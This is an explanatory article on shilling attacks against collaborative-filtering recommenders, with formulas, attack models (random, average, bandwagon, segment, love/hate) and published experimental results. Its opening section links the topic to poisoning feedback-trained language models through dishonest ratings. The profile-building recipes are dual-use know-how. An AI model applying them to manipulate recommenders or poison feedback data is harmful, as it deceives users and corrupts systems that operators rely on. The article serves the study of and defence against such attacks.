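# Shilling attacks on recommender systems and what they suggest about coordinated steering of feedback-trained language models

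## How collaborative filtering works and where a fake profile enters

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse, such as an online shop's books or a streaming service's films. Collaborative filtering, one of the oldest and most common methods, bases its recommendations on the ratings or behaviour of many other people and needs no description of the items. If readers who agree with you about ten novels also like an eleventh that you haven't opened, the system recommends it to you.

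A shilling attack exploits that dependence on other people. The attacker opens accounts under invented identities and enters ratings from each one to change what the system recommends to everyone else. Some researchers call this a profile injection attack. The ratings under one invented identity form a fake profile, and the item the attacker wants to promote or demote is the target item. A push attack makes the system recommend the target item more often, and a nuke attack makes it do so less often. For example, an author might push her own book and nuke a rival's.

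Feedback-trained language models can be attacked in a similar way. Their developers update them on people's judgments of their answers, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a choice between two answers. Submitting dishonest judgments is a form of data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering some of its training data. Researchers have studied the recommender version of this problem since 2002, measuring how many fake profiles an attack needs, how well software detects them and how attackers respond.

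That work began with O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002), whose *Promoting Recommendations* was the first published attack on collaborative filtering. O'Mahony, Hurley, Kushmerick and colleagues (2004) supplied a theory in *Collaborative Recommendation: A Robustness Analysis*. They defined robustness as the ability to make recommendations despite noisy ratings, whether or not the noise was deliberate. They divided it into accuracy, which concerns the whole system, and stability, which concerns how far an attack moves the output for the targeted item. Also in 2004, Lam and Riedl compared two algorithms under attack in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* and asked whether fake profiles changed the lists that people see. Both belonged to GroupLens, the University of Minnesota group that runs the film recommender MovieLens, and they found it unnerving that their own system might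 already be under an attack they couldn't see. They also had in mind that Sony Pictures had admitted in June 2001 to promoting films with quotes from critics who did not exist, and that Amazon had found people abusing its recommenders at least twice.

### The ratings table

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with one row per user and one column per item. A filled cell holds a rating, often one to five stars. In a shop that collects no ratings, the cell may record only that the person bought the item. Nearly all the cells are empty. For example, the MovieLens data set used in many attack experiments has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, which fill about 6% of the table.

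Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2011), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, distinguish two tasks. Prediction estimates a user's rating for an item, filling an empty cell in the ratings matrix, and recommendation produces a short ranked list. Most systems recommend by predicting a rating for each item the user hasn't rated, sorting the items by predicted rating and showing the top few.

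A user's row in the table is that user's profile. An attacker adds a row just as a new user does, and the table doesn't record whether a row came from a person with opinions or from a script.

Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) observe in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that in an ordinary information system, an unknown user who could change the system's behaviour would already amount to an attack. A recommender is designed to let the public change its behaviour. It must let unknown users do so because every genuine user starts as one, and users' ratings are the only data collaborative filtering has.

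Operators can still make fake profiles harder to create by requiring registration or a captcha (a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups). Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, doubts that this settles much. Attackers can use cheap outsourced labour to fill in the forms, each hurdle drives away genuine users whose ratings the system needs, and neither measure helps where the system infers preferences from browsing logs. Operators can also discard strange-looking profiles, but they risk removing genuine users with odd tastes, whose profiles can look a lot like attacks. A main attraction of collaborative filtering is that it can serve these users by finding others who share their tastes.

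### User-based filtering

The classic algorithm, user-based nearest-neighbour filtering, looks for people whose past ratings resemble yours and combines their opinions. It has three steps.

The first is to measure how similar two users are. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation over the items that both have rated. For users $u$ and $v$, with $I_{uv}$ the set of items they share,

$$w_{u,v} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_{uv}} (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in I_{uv}} (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i \in I_{uv}} (r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

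where $r_{u,i}$ is $u$'s rating of item $i$ and $\bar r_u$ is $u$'s average over the shared items. The result runs from 1 (their ratings rise and fall together) to −1 (they move in opposite directions). Because the formula subtracts each person's average, a harsh rater and a generous one can still correlate perfectly.

Next, the algorithm takes the users who have rated the item and keeps the $k$ most similar. Lam and Riedl, like Williams, set $k$ to 20 and dropped anyone whose correlation was below 0.1.

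Finally it combines those neighbours' ratings into a prediction:

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v \in V} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v \in V} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $V$ is the set of neighbours, and each average now covers everything the person has rated. For each neighbour, the algorithm takes the gap between their rating of this item and their average rating. It combines these gaps, giving more weight to closer neighbours, and adds the result to the user's own average.

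An attacker controls every rating in a fake profile's row. A five-star rating for the target item makes the gap $r_{v,i}-\bar r_v$ large if the profile's other ratings are middling. Those other ratings determine the weight $w_{u,v}$. A profile that rates only the target item shares no rated items with users who haven't rated it, so it has no correlation with them and never becomes their neighbour. Fake profiles therefore also rate filler items, which attackers choose by several methods to make the profiles resemble genuine users.

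The attacker can't change your ratings, your average or your correlation with any genuine user. But the neighbourhood has a fixed number of places, so a fake profile that correlates with you more strongly than a genuine neighbour takes that neighbour's place.

Pearson correlation also has a weakness that helps short profiles. If two people share only two items, the formula can return only 1 or −1 (or no value at all, if either person gave both items the same rating). Ekstrand and colleagues describe the standard correction, which multiplies the correlation by $\min(n/50,\,1)$, where $n$ is the number of shared items. Designers introduced it for accuracy, but it also weakens fake profiles with few ratings. Lam and Riedl noted that the similarities of such profiles were now too small for the algorithm to consider, so they made theirs rate every film in the system. This takes an automated attacker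 little extra effort, since adding ratings is easier than creating accounts.

### Alice and Eve

Williams gives an example with six books. Alice has rated four of them, at 5, 2, 3 and 3. The system has to predict her rating for a book by Eve that she hasn't rated. Seven genuine users have rated Eve's book, all at 1 or 2. Eve then adds three fake profiles.

| Profile | Correlation with Alice | Rating of Eve's book |
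|---|---|---|
| User 6 | 0.94 | 2 |
| User 2 | 0.76 | 2 |
| User 3 | 0.72 | 1 |
| User 4 | 0.21 | 1 |
| User 1 | −1.00 | 1 |
| User 5 | −1.00 | 2 |
| User 7 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Eve's profile 1 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Eve's profile 2 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Eve's profile 3 | 0.93 | 5 |

User 6 is Alice's nearest genuine neighbour. They share three books, which Alice rated 5, 2 and 3 and User 6 rated 4, 3 and 3. Alice's ratings differ from her average for those books by +1.67, −1.33 and −0.33, and User 6's differ from their own average by +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The products of these differences add up to 1.667, and dividing that by the correlation formula's denominator, 1.764, gives a correlation of 0.94.

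For simplicity, Williams has the system copy the rating of the single nearest neighbour. Before the attack, it predicts that Alice would rate the book 2, so it doesn't recommend the book to her. After the attack, her nearest neighbour is Eve's profile 1, with a similarity of 1.00, and the predicted rating is 5.

The full formula with one neighbour gives a similar but milder result. Alice's average rating is 3.25. User 6 averages 3 and gave the book 2, one point below that average, so the prediction for Alice is 2.25. Eve's profile 1 averages 3.75 and gave the book 5, which is 1.25 points above, so using it as the neighbour instead raises the prediction to 4.5.

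Correcting for small overlaps would not have protected Alice. Eve's profile 1 has a perfect 1.00 based on only two shared books, and the correction lowers it to 1.00 × 2/50 = 0.040, behind User 6 at 0.94 × 3/50 = 0.056. But Eve's profile 3 shares four books with Alice and ranks ahead of both, at 0.93 × 4/50 = 0.074. (In a real system all of these would fall below the 0.1 cut-off, but only the order matters here.) Using more neighbours doesn't help either, at least at this scale. Burke and colleagues worked through an earlier version of the example with the three nearest neighbours instead of one. Two of the three were Eve's, and the system still recommended her book.

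A nuke attack uses the same method to lower an item's predicted rating. In Williams's companion example, Alice's nearest genuine neighbour gives a competitor's book a neutral 3. Eve adds profiles that resemble Alice's, each with a rating of 1 for the book, and Alice's predicted rating falls to 1.

### Item-based filtering and matrix factorization

Item-based filtering compares columns. Two books are similar if people tend to either like both or dislike both, and the system predicts your rating of a book from your own ratings of the books most similar to it. Ekstrand and colleagues count it among the most widely deployed techniques. One reason is that item similarities change slowly when there are many more users than items, so the operator can compute them in advance and make predictions quickly.

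Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, use a similarity measure called adjusted cosine. For items $i$ and $j$, summing over the users $U$ who rated both,

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\sum_{u \in U} (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_{u \in U} (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{u \in U} (r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)^2}}$$

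It looks like the Pearson formula, but the sums run down two columns, and what the formula subtracts is each user's average, so that generous raters don't make every pair of items look alike. The prediction is a weighted average,

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j \in J} |s_{i,j}|}$$

where $J$ holds the items most similar to $i$ that the user has rated. The usual choice is again 20, and the algorithm ignores items with negative similarity.

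Eve's position is weaker here. The prediction is an average of Alice's own ratings, so it cannot exceed the highest rating she gave to any of the similar books, however many profiles Eve adds. Eve also writes every entry in a fake row, but she can only add entries to a column that genuine users have already partly filled.

She can still influence which books count as similar. Each fake profile that rates both her book and another book adds one product to the numerator of the similarity formula. If the profile gives both books the maximum rating and its other ratings are low, that product is large and positive. So Eve should pick a book that Alice loves and rate it alongside her own. In an example by Burke and colleagues, five fake profiles of this kind moved the similarity between the target item and Alice's favourite from −0.78 to 0.77. Eve doesn't need to know Alice personally because,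 as Mobasher and colleagues point out, it is enough to know that a book is popular with a group Alice belongs to. If the operator computes similarities in advance, the new profiles take effect at the next recomputation.

Matrix factorization predicts ratings from hidden factors instead of neighbours. It assumes that a modest number of these factors explain most of the ratings. One factor might roughly correspond to a taste for science fiction, though nobody labels the factors. Each user gets a number for interest in each factor, each item gets a number for its relevance to each factor, and the predicted rating is essentially the sum of interest times relevance across the factors. Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings. A fake profile enters as extra training data, and it affects Alice's predictions only by shifting the numbers for the target item or for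 the factors that all users share. Ekstrand and colleagues expect this to make manipulation harder, because users have less direct effect on one another's predictions.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers describe the scale of an attack with two percentages. Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of genuine profiles:

$$\text{attack size} = \frac{\text{fake profiles}}{\text{genuine profiles}} \times 100\%$$

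In the MovieLens data set with 943 users, a 1% attack means nine or ten fake profiles. Filler size is the share of all items that a fake profile rates as filler:

$$\text{filler size} = \frac{\text{filler items in the profile}}{\text{all items}} \times 100\%$$

At a filler size of 3%, each fake profile in that data set rates about 50 films besides the target.

For the effect, the commonest measure is prediction shift, the average change in the predicted rating of the target item. It puts a number on what O'Mahony's group meant by stability. If $p_{u,i}$ is the prediction for user $u$ before the attack and $p'_{u,i}$ the prediction after it, then over a set of test users $U_T$

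$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|U_T|}\sum_{u \in U_T} \left(p'_{u,i} - p_{u,i}\right)$$

The shift is positive for a successful push attack and negative for a successful nuke attack. Experimenters usually attack many items in turn and average the results. For Alice alone, under the copy-the-nearest-neighbour rule, the shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

Hit ratio is the share of users whose list of top recommendations contains the target item. Let $H_{u,i}$ be 1 if item $i$ is among the top $N$ recommendations for user $u$, and 0 otherwise. Then

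$$\text{HitRatio}_i = \frac{1}{|U_T|}\sum_{u \in U_T} H_{u,i}$$

An attack with a smaller prediction shift can have a higher hit ratio, because a book's place on a list also depends on the predicted ratings of other books. Suppose the last book on Alice's top ten has a predicted rating of 4.4. An attack that raises a book from 1.8 to 3.3 shifts its prediction by 1.5 but leaves it off her list. Raising a different book from 4.2 to 4.5 is a shift of only 0.3, but it gets that book onto the list. Fake profiles rate filler items as well as the target, so the attack may also change the predictions for the books that the target has to beat.

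Lam and Riedl supported this point with data on how people use MovieLens. Half of the 137,991 recommendation searches they examined ended within the first 40 films displayed, and 79% ended within the first 80, so almost nobody would have seen the effect of a change in the prediction for the 500th film. They therefore counted how many target items appeared in each user's top 40. If three films tied for the last two places and one was the target, it counted as two-thirds of an appearance, because a random ordering would show it two times out of three.

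## How fake profiles are built to look like real users

In the worked example, Eve's profiles match Alice's taste closely. A real attacker usually can't read Alice's ratings and has to guess what will correlate with strangers. Researchers have worked out several recipes for doing this, which they call attack models. They all use the same basic profile, which Williams divides into four parts:

- The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack.
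- Selected items are a small group that the attacker picks for a purpose, such as best-sellers. They usually get the highest rating, so that the profile resembles people who like them.
- Filler items are usually random picks from the rest of the catalogue, and they make up most of the ratings.
- Unrated items are everything else.

In the MovieLens data set of 1,682 films, a profile with one target, five selected items and 50 filler items leaves 1,626 films unrated. An attack model is a rule for choosing and rating the selected and filler items. Some models use no selected items.

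### Knowledge cost and execution cost

Mobasher and colleagues divide the effort an attack takes into knowledge cost, which is the effort of gathering information about the system or its users, and execution cost, which is the effort of adding the profiles and ratings. A script can automate the second part, but a site can limit how fast anyone builds a profile. An attack that needs only a few short profiles is therefore more practical, and also harder to notice.

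The number of ratings an attack needs varies enormously. In the largest attacks by Lam and Riedl, 100 fake profiles each rated all 3,404 films, for a total of about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as genuine users had entered. Lam and Riedl weren't trying to save effort or avoid detection, and they conceded that an operator could catch such profiles by their unreasonable length. A 1% attack on the smaller MovieLens data set, at a filler size of 3%, takes about 500 ratings.

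The sampling attack, which O'Mahony's group used in 2004, copies whole genuine profiles from the database and adds a rating for the target. It shows how unstable an algorithm can be, but it requires the most knowledge of any attack and is the least practical, because the attacker needs access to the ratings themselves.

### Random and average attacks

Lam and Riedl's two attacks require much less information. In the random attack, every filler rating is drawn at random around the average of all ratings in the system. They used a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the figures for their data. An outsider could estimate both from a sample of users' ratings.

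A random profile correlates with real users only by chance. The correlation is zero on average, but individual correlations vary, and the algorithm keeps only the highest. If two people share $n$ items and their ratings are unrelated, the correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. With 10 shared films that is 0.33, so roughly one random profile in six will correlate with Alice at 0.33 or better. With 50 shared films the standard deviation falls to 0.14. Correcting for small overlaps shrinks these chance correlations further, and real users who share Alice's taste will often rank higher.

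The random attack is therefore a weak way to push an item, and it may also be laborious. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues write in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that it usually needs a rating for every item in the database, although in Williams's own experiments it was most effective at a filler size of 6%.

The average attack differs from the random attack only in that the attacker draws each filler rating around that item's own average. A film that most people love gets a high rating and a flop gets a low one. Most users agree with the general verdict to some extent, so the fake profile correlates positively with most of them without relying on chance. This makes the attack much better at promoting items in systems that use user-based filtering.

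The attacker must know the average rating of every filler item, but these averages can be easy to find. MovieLens displayed its own, and the Internet Movie Database publishes similar ones. Later experiments also showed that the attack works with few filler items, so an attacker might need only 50 averages. However, an attacker who looks up only 50 must reuse the same 50 films in every profile, and an operator can look for that repetition.

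### The bandwagon attack

The bandwagon attack gives the highest rating to the target and a handful of best-sellers, and fills the rest of the profile as the random attack does. It exploits Zipf's law, the tendency of a few items to attract most of the ratings. Nearly every user has rated some of the best-sellers, so the fake profile shares rated items with nearly everyone. Many users also rated those items above their own average, which makes their ratings correlate positively with the fake profile's.

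The attacker only needs to know what sells well, which anyone can learn from a best-seller list or box-office chart without looking at the recommender. Williams tested this with the five films that had the most ratings in the data set, including *Star Wars*, *Return of the Jedi* and *Titanic*. This selection used inside information, but Williams checked public box-office lists and found that anyone would have listed these films as widely seen. Against user-based filtering, the attack did nearly as well as the average attack.

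An attacker can also allow for users who dislike best-sellers. Burke and colleagues point out that the fake profiles need not rate these books highly, since what matters is that most people have an opinion of them. In their example, Eve's profiles give three best-selling books different mixtures of high and low ratings. Some profiles correlate perfectly with Alice's ratings and one correlates at −1. The algorithm ignores the bad match, so Eve wastes only that profile. However, the perfect matches are based on only two shared books, and Burke and colleagues expect real systems to require more overlap, which would mean using more best-sellers.

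Researchers still disagree about how much an attacker can do with public information. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the domain. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues were more sceptical in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*. They simulated attackers who knew only what they could collect by crawling a site's public pages, and stopped each crawl after 0.5% of the users and items. They then tested random, average, bandwagon and sampling attacks on a nearest-neighbour recommender.

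The attacks worked with almost every crawling method on a small film site with 1,507 users, but with none on a book site where users had filled only 0.28% of the ratings table, or on the larger data sets. Predicted ratings often rose by about a point, but that rarely put the target in the top ten. The sparse tables are closer to those of real shops, so this is serious evidence against the average and sampling attacks. It is weaker evidence against the bandwagon attack, because these attackers also had to find the popular items by crawling, which an attacker with a newspaper's best-seller list would not need to do.

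### The segment attack

Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to work against item-based filtering, where the attacks above are weak. Suppose Eve has written a fantasy book for children. Her fake profiles give the highest rating to her book and to books that fantasy readers love, such as the Harry Potter series, and the lowest rating to the filler items. She needs to know only what the group likes, which is usually public. To test the attack on horror fans, Mobasher and colleagues took five well-known films from online lists: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*.

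The low filler ratings do much of the work, because they enlarge the product that each profile adds to the similarity formula. Take a profile with 50 filler items and five selected items, and compare the products for the target and a book the group likes:

- In a bandwagon-style profile, the filler ratings average 3.6, so the whole profile averages 3.75. The target and the selected book are each 1.25 above that, and the product is 1.6.
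- In a segment profile, the filler ratings are all 1, so the whole profile averages 1.43. The target and the selected book are each 3.57 above that, and the product is 12.8.

One segment profile therefore adds about eight times as much to the numerator of the similarity formula. It adds the same amount to each of the two sums in the denominator, which moves the similarity towards 1. The filler items are rated slightly below the profile's average, so their products with the target are negative. This makes the target less similar to books outside the genre, which then tend to drop out of the prediction.

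The prediction for a fantasy reader is then mostly an average of that reader's own ratings of fantasy books, which are high because Eve chose books that the group loves.

The attack also works against user-based filtering, because a profile that rates fantasy high and everything else low correlates with users who also prefer fantasy. It has little effect on other users, but Eve may not mind, since they were unlikely to buy the book. Williams also notes that recommending children's fantasy to readers of motorcycle books invites complaints and suspicion.

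Eve might also want to push her book and nuke rival fantasy books in the same profiles. Burke and colleagues explain that this fails against user-based filtering because fantasy readers like some of the rivals, so a profile that gives them low ratings becomes less similar to the readers Eve wants to reach. A separate nuke attack on each rival would avoid the problem but could take a huge number of profiles in a crowded genre.

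### The love/hate attack, and why nuking is different

Any of these models can become a nuke attack if the attacker gives the target the lowest rating, and early researchers assumed that the results would mirror those for pushing. Williams found otherwise. The average attack was the best way to push an item against user-based filtering, but one of the worst ways to nuke one, and even the random attack beat it. (In Lam and Riedl's earlier tests, whose profiles rated every film, the average attack had beaten the random attack in both directions.)

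The love/hate attack was the best nuke attack in Williams's tests, and also the simplest. It gives random filler items the highest rating and the target the lowest. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the system, its users or its ratings.

Part of the explanation is in the prediction formula, which uses the gap between a neighbour's rating of the target and that neighbour's average rating. With 50 filler items, an average-attack profile that nukes the target has an average of 3.55 and a gap of −2.55. A love/hate profile has an average of 4.92 and a gap of −3.92, so it lowers the prediction much more at the same weight. A strong pull is also more useful in a nuke attack because an item with an average rating of 3.6 can lose 2.6 points on a five-point scale but gain only 1.4. Neither point explains why the random attack overtook the average attack, which Williams called somewhat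 surprising.

The weight given to love/hate profiles is harder to explain. If the program averages each person's ratings over the shared films only, a profile that gave all of them a 5 has no variation, so its correlation is undefined. The software probably averaged over everything the person had rated, which is how Mobasher and colleagues (including Williams) define it. The single 1 for the target then lowers the fake profile's average to just below 5, so every filler rating counts as slightly above average. As a result, the profile correlates positively with anyone who, on balance, rated the shared films above their own average.

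Love/hate profiles should have little effect on item-based filtering. They make the target less similar to the filler items, but the algorithm discards negative similarities and predicts ratings from the similar items that remain.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | Target item | What the attacker must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the overall average | Highest or lowest | The overall average | Matches users only by luck |
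| Average | None | Random ratings around each item's average | Highest or lowest | The average of each filler item | Item-based filtering |
| Bandwagon | Best-sellers, highest rating | Random ratings around the overall average | Highest | What sells well | Item-based filtering |
| Segment | Items a chosen group likes, highest rating | Lowest rating | Highest | What the group likes | Users outside the group |
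| Love/hate | None | Highest rating | Lowest | Nothing | Item-based filtering |

### Six dimensions of an attack

In 2004, Lam and Riedl proposed six dimensions for describing any shilling attack, the first of which is intent. Besides pushing or nuking an item, an attacker may want to ruin the recommendations as a whole, so that users lose trust and move to a competitor. Nobody had studied that kind of sabotage at the time.

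Their next dimension is targets, meaning the items and users the attack is meant to affect. A narrow attack attracts less attention than a broad one, which might, in their example, make a heavy metal album suddenly appear among a classical music lover's recommendations. All attacks known at the time targeted broad groups of users. Lam and Riedl guessed that narrower ones would be more effective, easier to design and harder to detect, and the segment attack, published a year later, confirmed at least the first guess.

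Required knowledge is what the attacker must know about the items, users, ratings and algorithm. Cost includes the effort of acquiring that knowledge, the number of profiles and ratings, the difficulty of getting past obstacles such as captchas, and any computing or planning the attack needs. Mobasher and colleagues' two costs are a simpler version of these dimensions.

Algorithm dependence is how much an attack relies on a weakness in one kind of recommender. Lam and Riedl expected specialized attacks to need fewer resources for the same effect, but the attacker must first find out which algorithm the site uses. Burke and colleagues describe a probing attack that can do this, in which the attacker makes a series of small adjustments and watches how the recommendations change.

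The last dimension is detectability by operators and ordinary users. Lam and Riedl expected it to change quickly as detection improved, much as spammers and email filters keep adapting to each other.

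## How small a share of profiles changed recommendations

A hundred fake profiles took over more than a quarter of the average user's top 40 recommendations in the user-based system that Lam and Riedl attacked. The system had 7,463 genuine users, so the fake profiles amounted to 1.3% of that number.

The data came from MovieLens and held 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films. The 22 target films included forthcoming releases, obscure films, controversial ones and old favourites. One had no ratings, and the most popular had 2,654. The researchers ran 24 attacks, one for every combination of algorithm (user-based or item-based), attack model (random or average), aim (push or nuke) and number of fake profiles (25, 50 or 100). Each fake profile rated every film and gave all 22 targets the same extreme rating, so each attack pushed or nuked all 22 at once.

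Here are the results of the push attacks. "Films per list" is the expected number of target films in a user's top 40, calculated from the percentage increases Lam and Riedl published.

| Attack | Fake profiles | User-based: prediction shift | User-based: films per list | Item-based: prediction shift | Item-based: films per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.57 | – | 0.24 |
| Random | 25 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
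| Random | 50 | 0.67 | 7.4 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Random | 100 | 0.83 | 10.0 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Average | 25 | 1.03 | 7.9 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Average | 50 | 1.19 | 10.1 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Average | 100 | 1.30 | 11.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

With 100 average-attack profiles, the average number of target films on a user-based list rose by 1,918%, from 0.57 to about 11.5. Since there were 22 target films, the average one went from appearing on 2.6% of users' lists to 52%. The attack also raised 48% of the predictions for target films to 5.

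An attack with 25 profiles, an attack size of 0.3%, raised predictions by 1.03 points, and quadrupling the number of profiles added only another 0.27. The neighbourhood has 20 places, so 25 profiles that all match a user well can fill them all.

The random attack gained more from extra profiles, because its profiles match a user only by chance. The average user in this data had rated 134 films. Over 134 shared films, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so roughly one random profile in eight gets past the 0.1 cut-off. That gives the user about three fake neighbours from 25 profiles and about twelve from 100.

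Nuking also worked. A hundred average-attack profiles lowered the user-based predictions by 0.96 points and removed 75% of the target films' appearances in top-40 lists, although those lists had held an average of only 0.57 target films before the attack. As the random attack grew from 25 profiles to 100, it lowered predictions further, but the drop in appearances oddly shrank from 39% to 32%.

The attacks barely changed overall accuracy. None that Lam and Riedl tested raised the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, by more than 0.023. The increase was small because the 22 target films had only 10,010 genuine ratings between them, about 1% of the total. Making the predictions for all of those ratings 1.3 points worse would have raised the overall error by only 0.013. The largest average push attack raised it by 0.019, so the filler ratings presumably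 also made predictions for other films slightly worse. Users would hardly notice a change that small, especially as MovieLens showed predictions in half-star steps, but an operator might, since researchers often treat such a difference between two algorithms as significant.

### The item-based system

Item-based filtering was much more resistant to attack. The strongest push attack on it shifted predictions by 0.47 points, slightly less than the weakest push attack on the user-based system, and almost no prediction reached 5. The average number of target films per recommendation list rose from 0.24 to at most 0.8.

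The two measures of success also ranked the attacks differently. With 100 profiles, the average attack moved predictions about seven times as far as the random attack but put fewer target films on people's lists, so an operator who watched only predictions would have misjudged which attack changed recommendations more. The average attack's effect on the lists shrank as the number of profiles grew.

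One nuke attack backfired, with the targets appearing 333% more often after a hundred random profiles gave them the lowest rating. Lam and Riedl weren't sure why, but they suspected something similar to what they had seen in small examples, where an attack pushed an item for some users while nuking it for others.

They advised operators to prefer item-based filtering, which in many domains recommends at least as well as user-based filtering. The advice was sound for the two attacks they had tried, which both target users in general.

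### A quarter of all ratings

An attack size of 1.3% is a share of profiles, and the fake profiles' share of ratings was much larger. The average genuine user had rated 134 films, while each fake profile rated 3,404, about 25 times as many. The 100 fake profiles therefore supplied about 340,000 of the 1.34 million ratings in the attacked system, or 25%. Even the smallest attack, with 25 profiles, supplied 8%.

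The share differs again for each target film, because it depends on how many genuine users have rated that film. The table covers five of the 22 targets. Its last two columns are plain averages of all the ratings, which are simpler than collaborative filtering but give an idea of how much the fake ratings count.

| Genuine ratings | Fake share, 25 profiles | Fake share, 100 profiles | Average rating before | Average after 100 fives |
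|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78% | 93% | 2.57 | 4.84 |
| 48 | 34% | 68% | 2.60 | 4.22 |
| 105 | 19% | 49% | 1.72 | 3.32 |
| 422 | 6% | 19% | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| 2,654 | 1% | 4% | 3.74 | 3.79 |

The same 100 fake profiles supplied 93% of the ratings for one film and under 4% for another. For 11 of the 22 films, fake ratings outnumbered genuine ones.

In user-based filtering, only people who have rated a film can serve as neighbours for predicting its rating. Six of the target films had fewer than 20 genuine ratings, too few to fill a neighbourhood of 20 for anyone, so Eve's profiles could enter those neighbourhoods without displacing genuine users.

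### Films with few ratings

Lam and Riedl expected three properties of a film to affect how easy it was to attack: how many ratings it had, how high they were and how widely they were spread. Only the number of ratings had a clear effect on the recommendation lists. In the user-based system, with 100 average-attack profiles added, a film's number of genuine ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in how much more often it reached people's top 40, and films with few ratings gained most.

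The other two properties mattered less. How much people already liked a film correlated with its prediction shift in both systems but made no difference to its gains on the lists. The spread of its ratings correlated with neither. In the item-based system, even the number of ratings had no clear effect on the lists, perhaps because a user's own ratings limit how high any prediction can go.

The result is based on 22 films, but Williams also found that items with few ratings were the most vulnerable and that fairly popular ones were still vulnerable.

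New items are therefore the natural target. They start with no ratings, and sellers want to push them because new products often sell at a premium. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films on the site, which partly motivated the experiments. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of this and found none. They suggested that operators collect the first ratings for a new item from professional critics or trusted volunteers, so that an attacker's ratings would not be the only ones.

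Protecting users' privacy could make recommender systems easier to attack. Lam and Riedl, in *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*, considered a site that keeps only as many ratings per person as it needs for good recommendations. Every item on such a site might have few enough ratings to be an easy target. But an attacker would have to work out which fake ratings the site would keep, which would make the attack harder.

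### Why a larger neighbourhood did not help

Lam and Riedl repeated some of the 2004 attacks on the user-based system with a neighbourhood of 500 users instead of 20. The results hardly changed, and the larger neighbourhood was if anything easier to attack. One reviewer had thought that the system was easy to attack only because its neighbourhood was so small. A few fake profiles can crowd out the genuine neighbours when there are only 20, so a larger neighbourhood should dilute them.

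The small number of ratings per film may explain this. Only four of the 22 target films had as many as 500 genuine ratings. For the other 18, a neighbourhood of 500 includes practically everyone, genuine or fake, who has rated the film and passes the similarity cut-off. A neighbourhood of 20 had room for at most 20 of Eve's 100 profiles, and close genuine matches could take some of those places. Enlarging the neighbourhood dilutes the fake profiles only if enough genuine raters are available to fill the added places, and obscure films have too few.

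### Shorter profiles

Williams's attacks needed far fewer ratings. Williams used the smaller MovieLens data set, attacked 50 target films one at a time and measured the effect on 50 test users. At an attack size of 5%, the average attack raised user-based predictions by 1.7 points on the five-point scale with a filler size of 3%, and the random attack raised them by just over 1.4 points with a filler size of 6%. Either increase is enough to move a film with an average rating to the top of the scale.

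A 5% attack on a system with 943 users adds 47 fake profiles. In the average attack, each one rates about 50 filler films and the target, for a total of about 2,400 fake ratings alongside 100,000 genuine ones, or about 2% of all ratings. These fake profiles were about half as long as the average genuine profile, which had 106 ratings. Screening for unreasonably long profiles would have caught all the fake profiles in the 2004 experiment but none of these.

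But the attack was large relative to the number of genuine ratings most target films had. Of the 50 films that Williams attacked, 33 had 50 or fewer genuine ratings. With 47 fake ratings added to each, about half or more of the ratings for each of those 33 films were fake.

There is also a technical reason to be careful with the figure of 1.7. A profile with fifty random filler films shares only about three films with a user who has rated 106. A correlation based on three films is often close to 1 or −1, so several of the 47 profiles will match almost any user nearly perfectly and outrank genuine neighbours who share many more films. The standard correction for small overlaps would prevent this by lowering even a perfect match on three films to 0.06, below the cut-off of 0.1.

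Lam and Riedl used that correction, which is why they made their profiles rate everything. The algorithm Williams describes has the cut-off but not the correction. A user-based system with both would probably ignore many of these short profiles, except when making recommendations for users who had rated several hundred films. The bandwagon attack should lose less of its effect, since nearly everyone has rated some of the best-sellers in its profiles. Going by the two experiments, attacking a user-based system takes a few very long profiles if it corrects for small overlaps, or a few dozen short ones if it doesn't.

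### Attacking one group of users

As in the 2004 experiments, Mobasher and colleagues found that the average attack had much less effect on an item-based system than on a user-based one. The bandwagon attack had slightly less effect than the average attack. They then tested the segment attack on horror fans.

They counted users as horror fans, or "in-segment users" in the literature, if those users had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of the five films on the horror list. They kept the sets of three films that at least 50 users had rated this highly, drew 50 of these users at random and averaged the results.

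Williams and colleagues reported that an attack size of 1%, about ten fake profiles, raised the item-based system's predictions for in-segment users by 0.6 points. In 2004, 100 profiles that rated every film had raised the item-based system's predictions by less, though that result came from different data and was averaged over all users. The target also appeared in in-segment users' recommendations much more often than it did under the average attack. The effect on user-based filtering was even larger.

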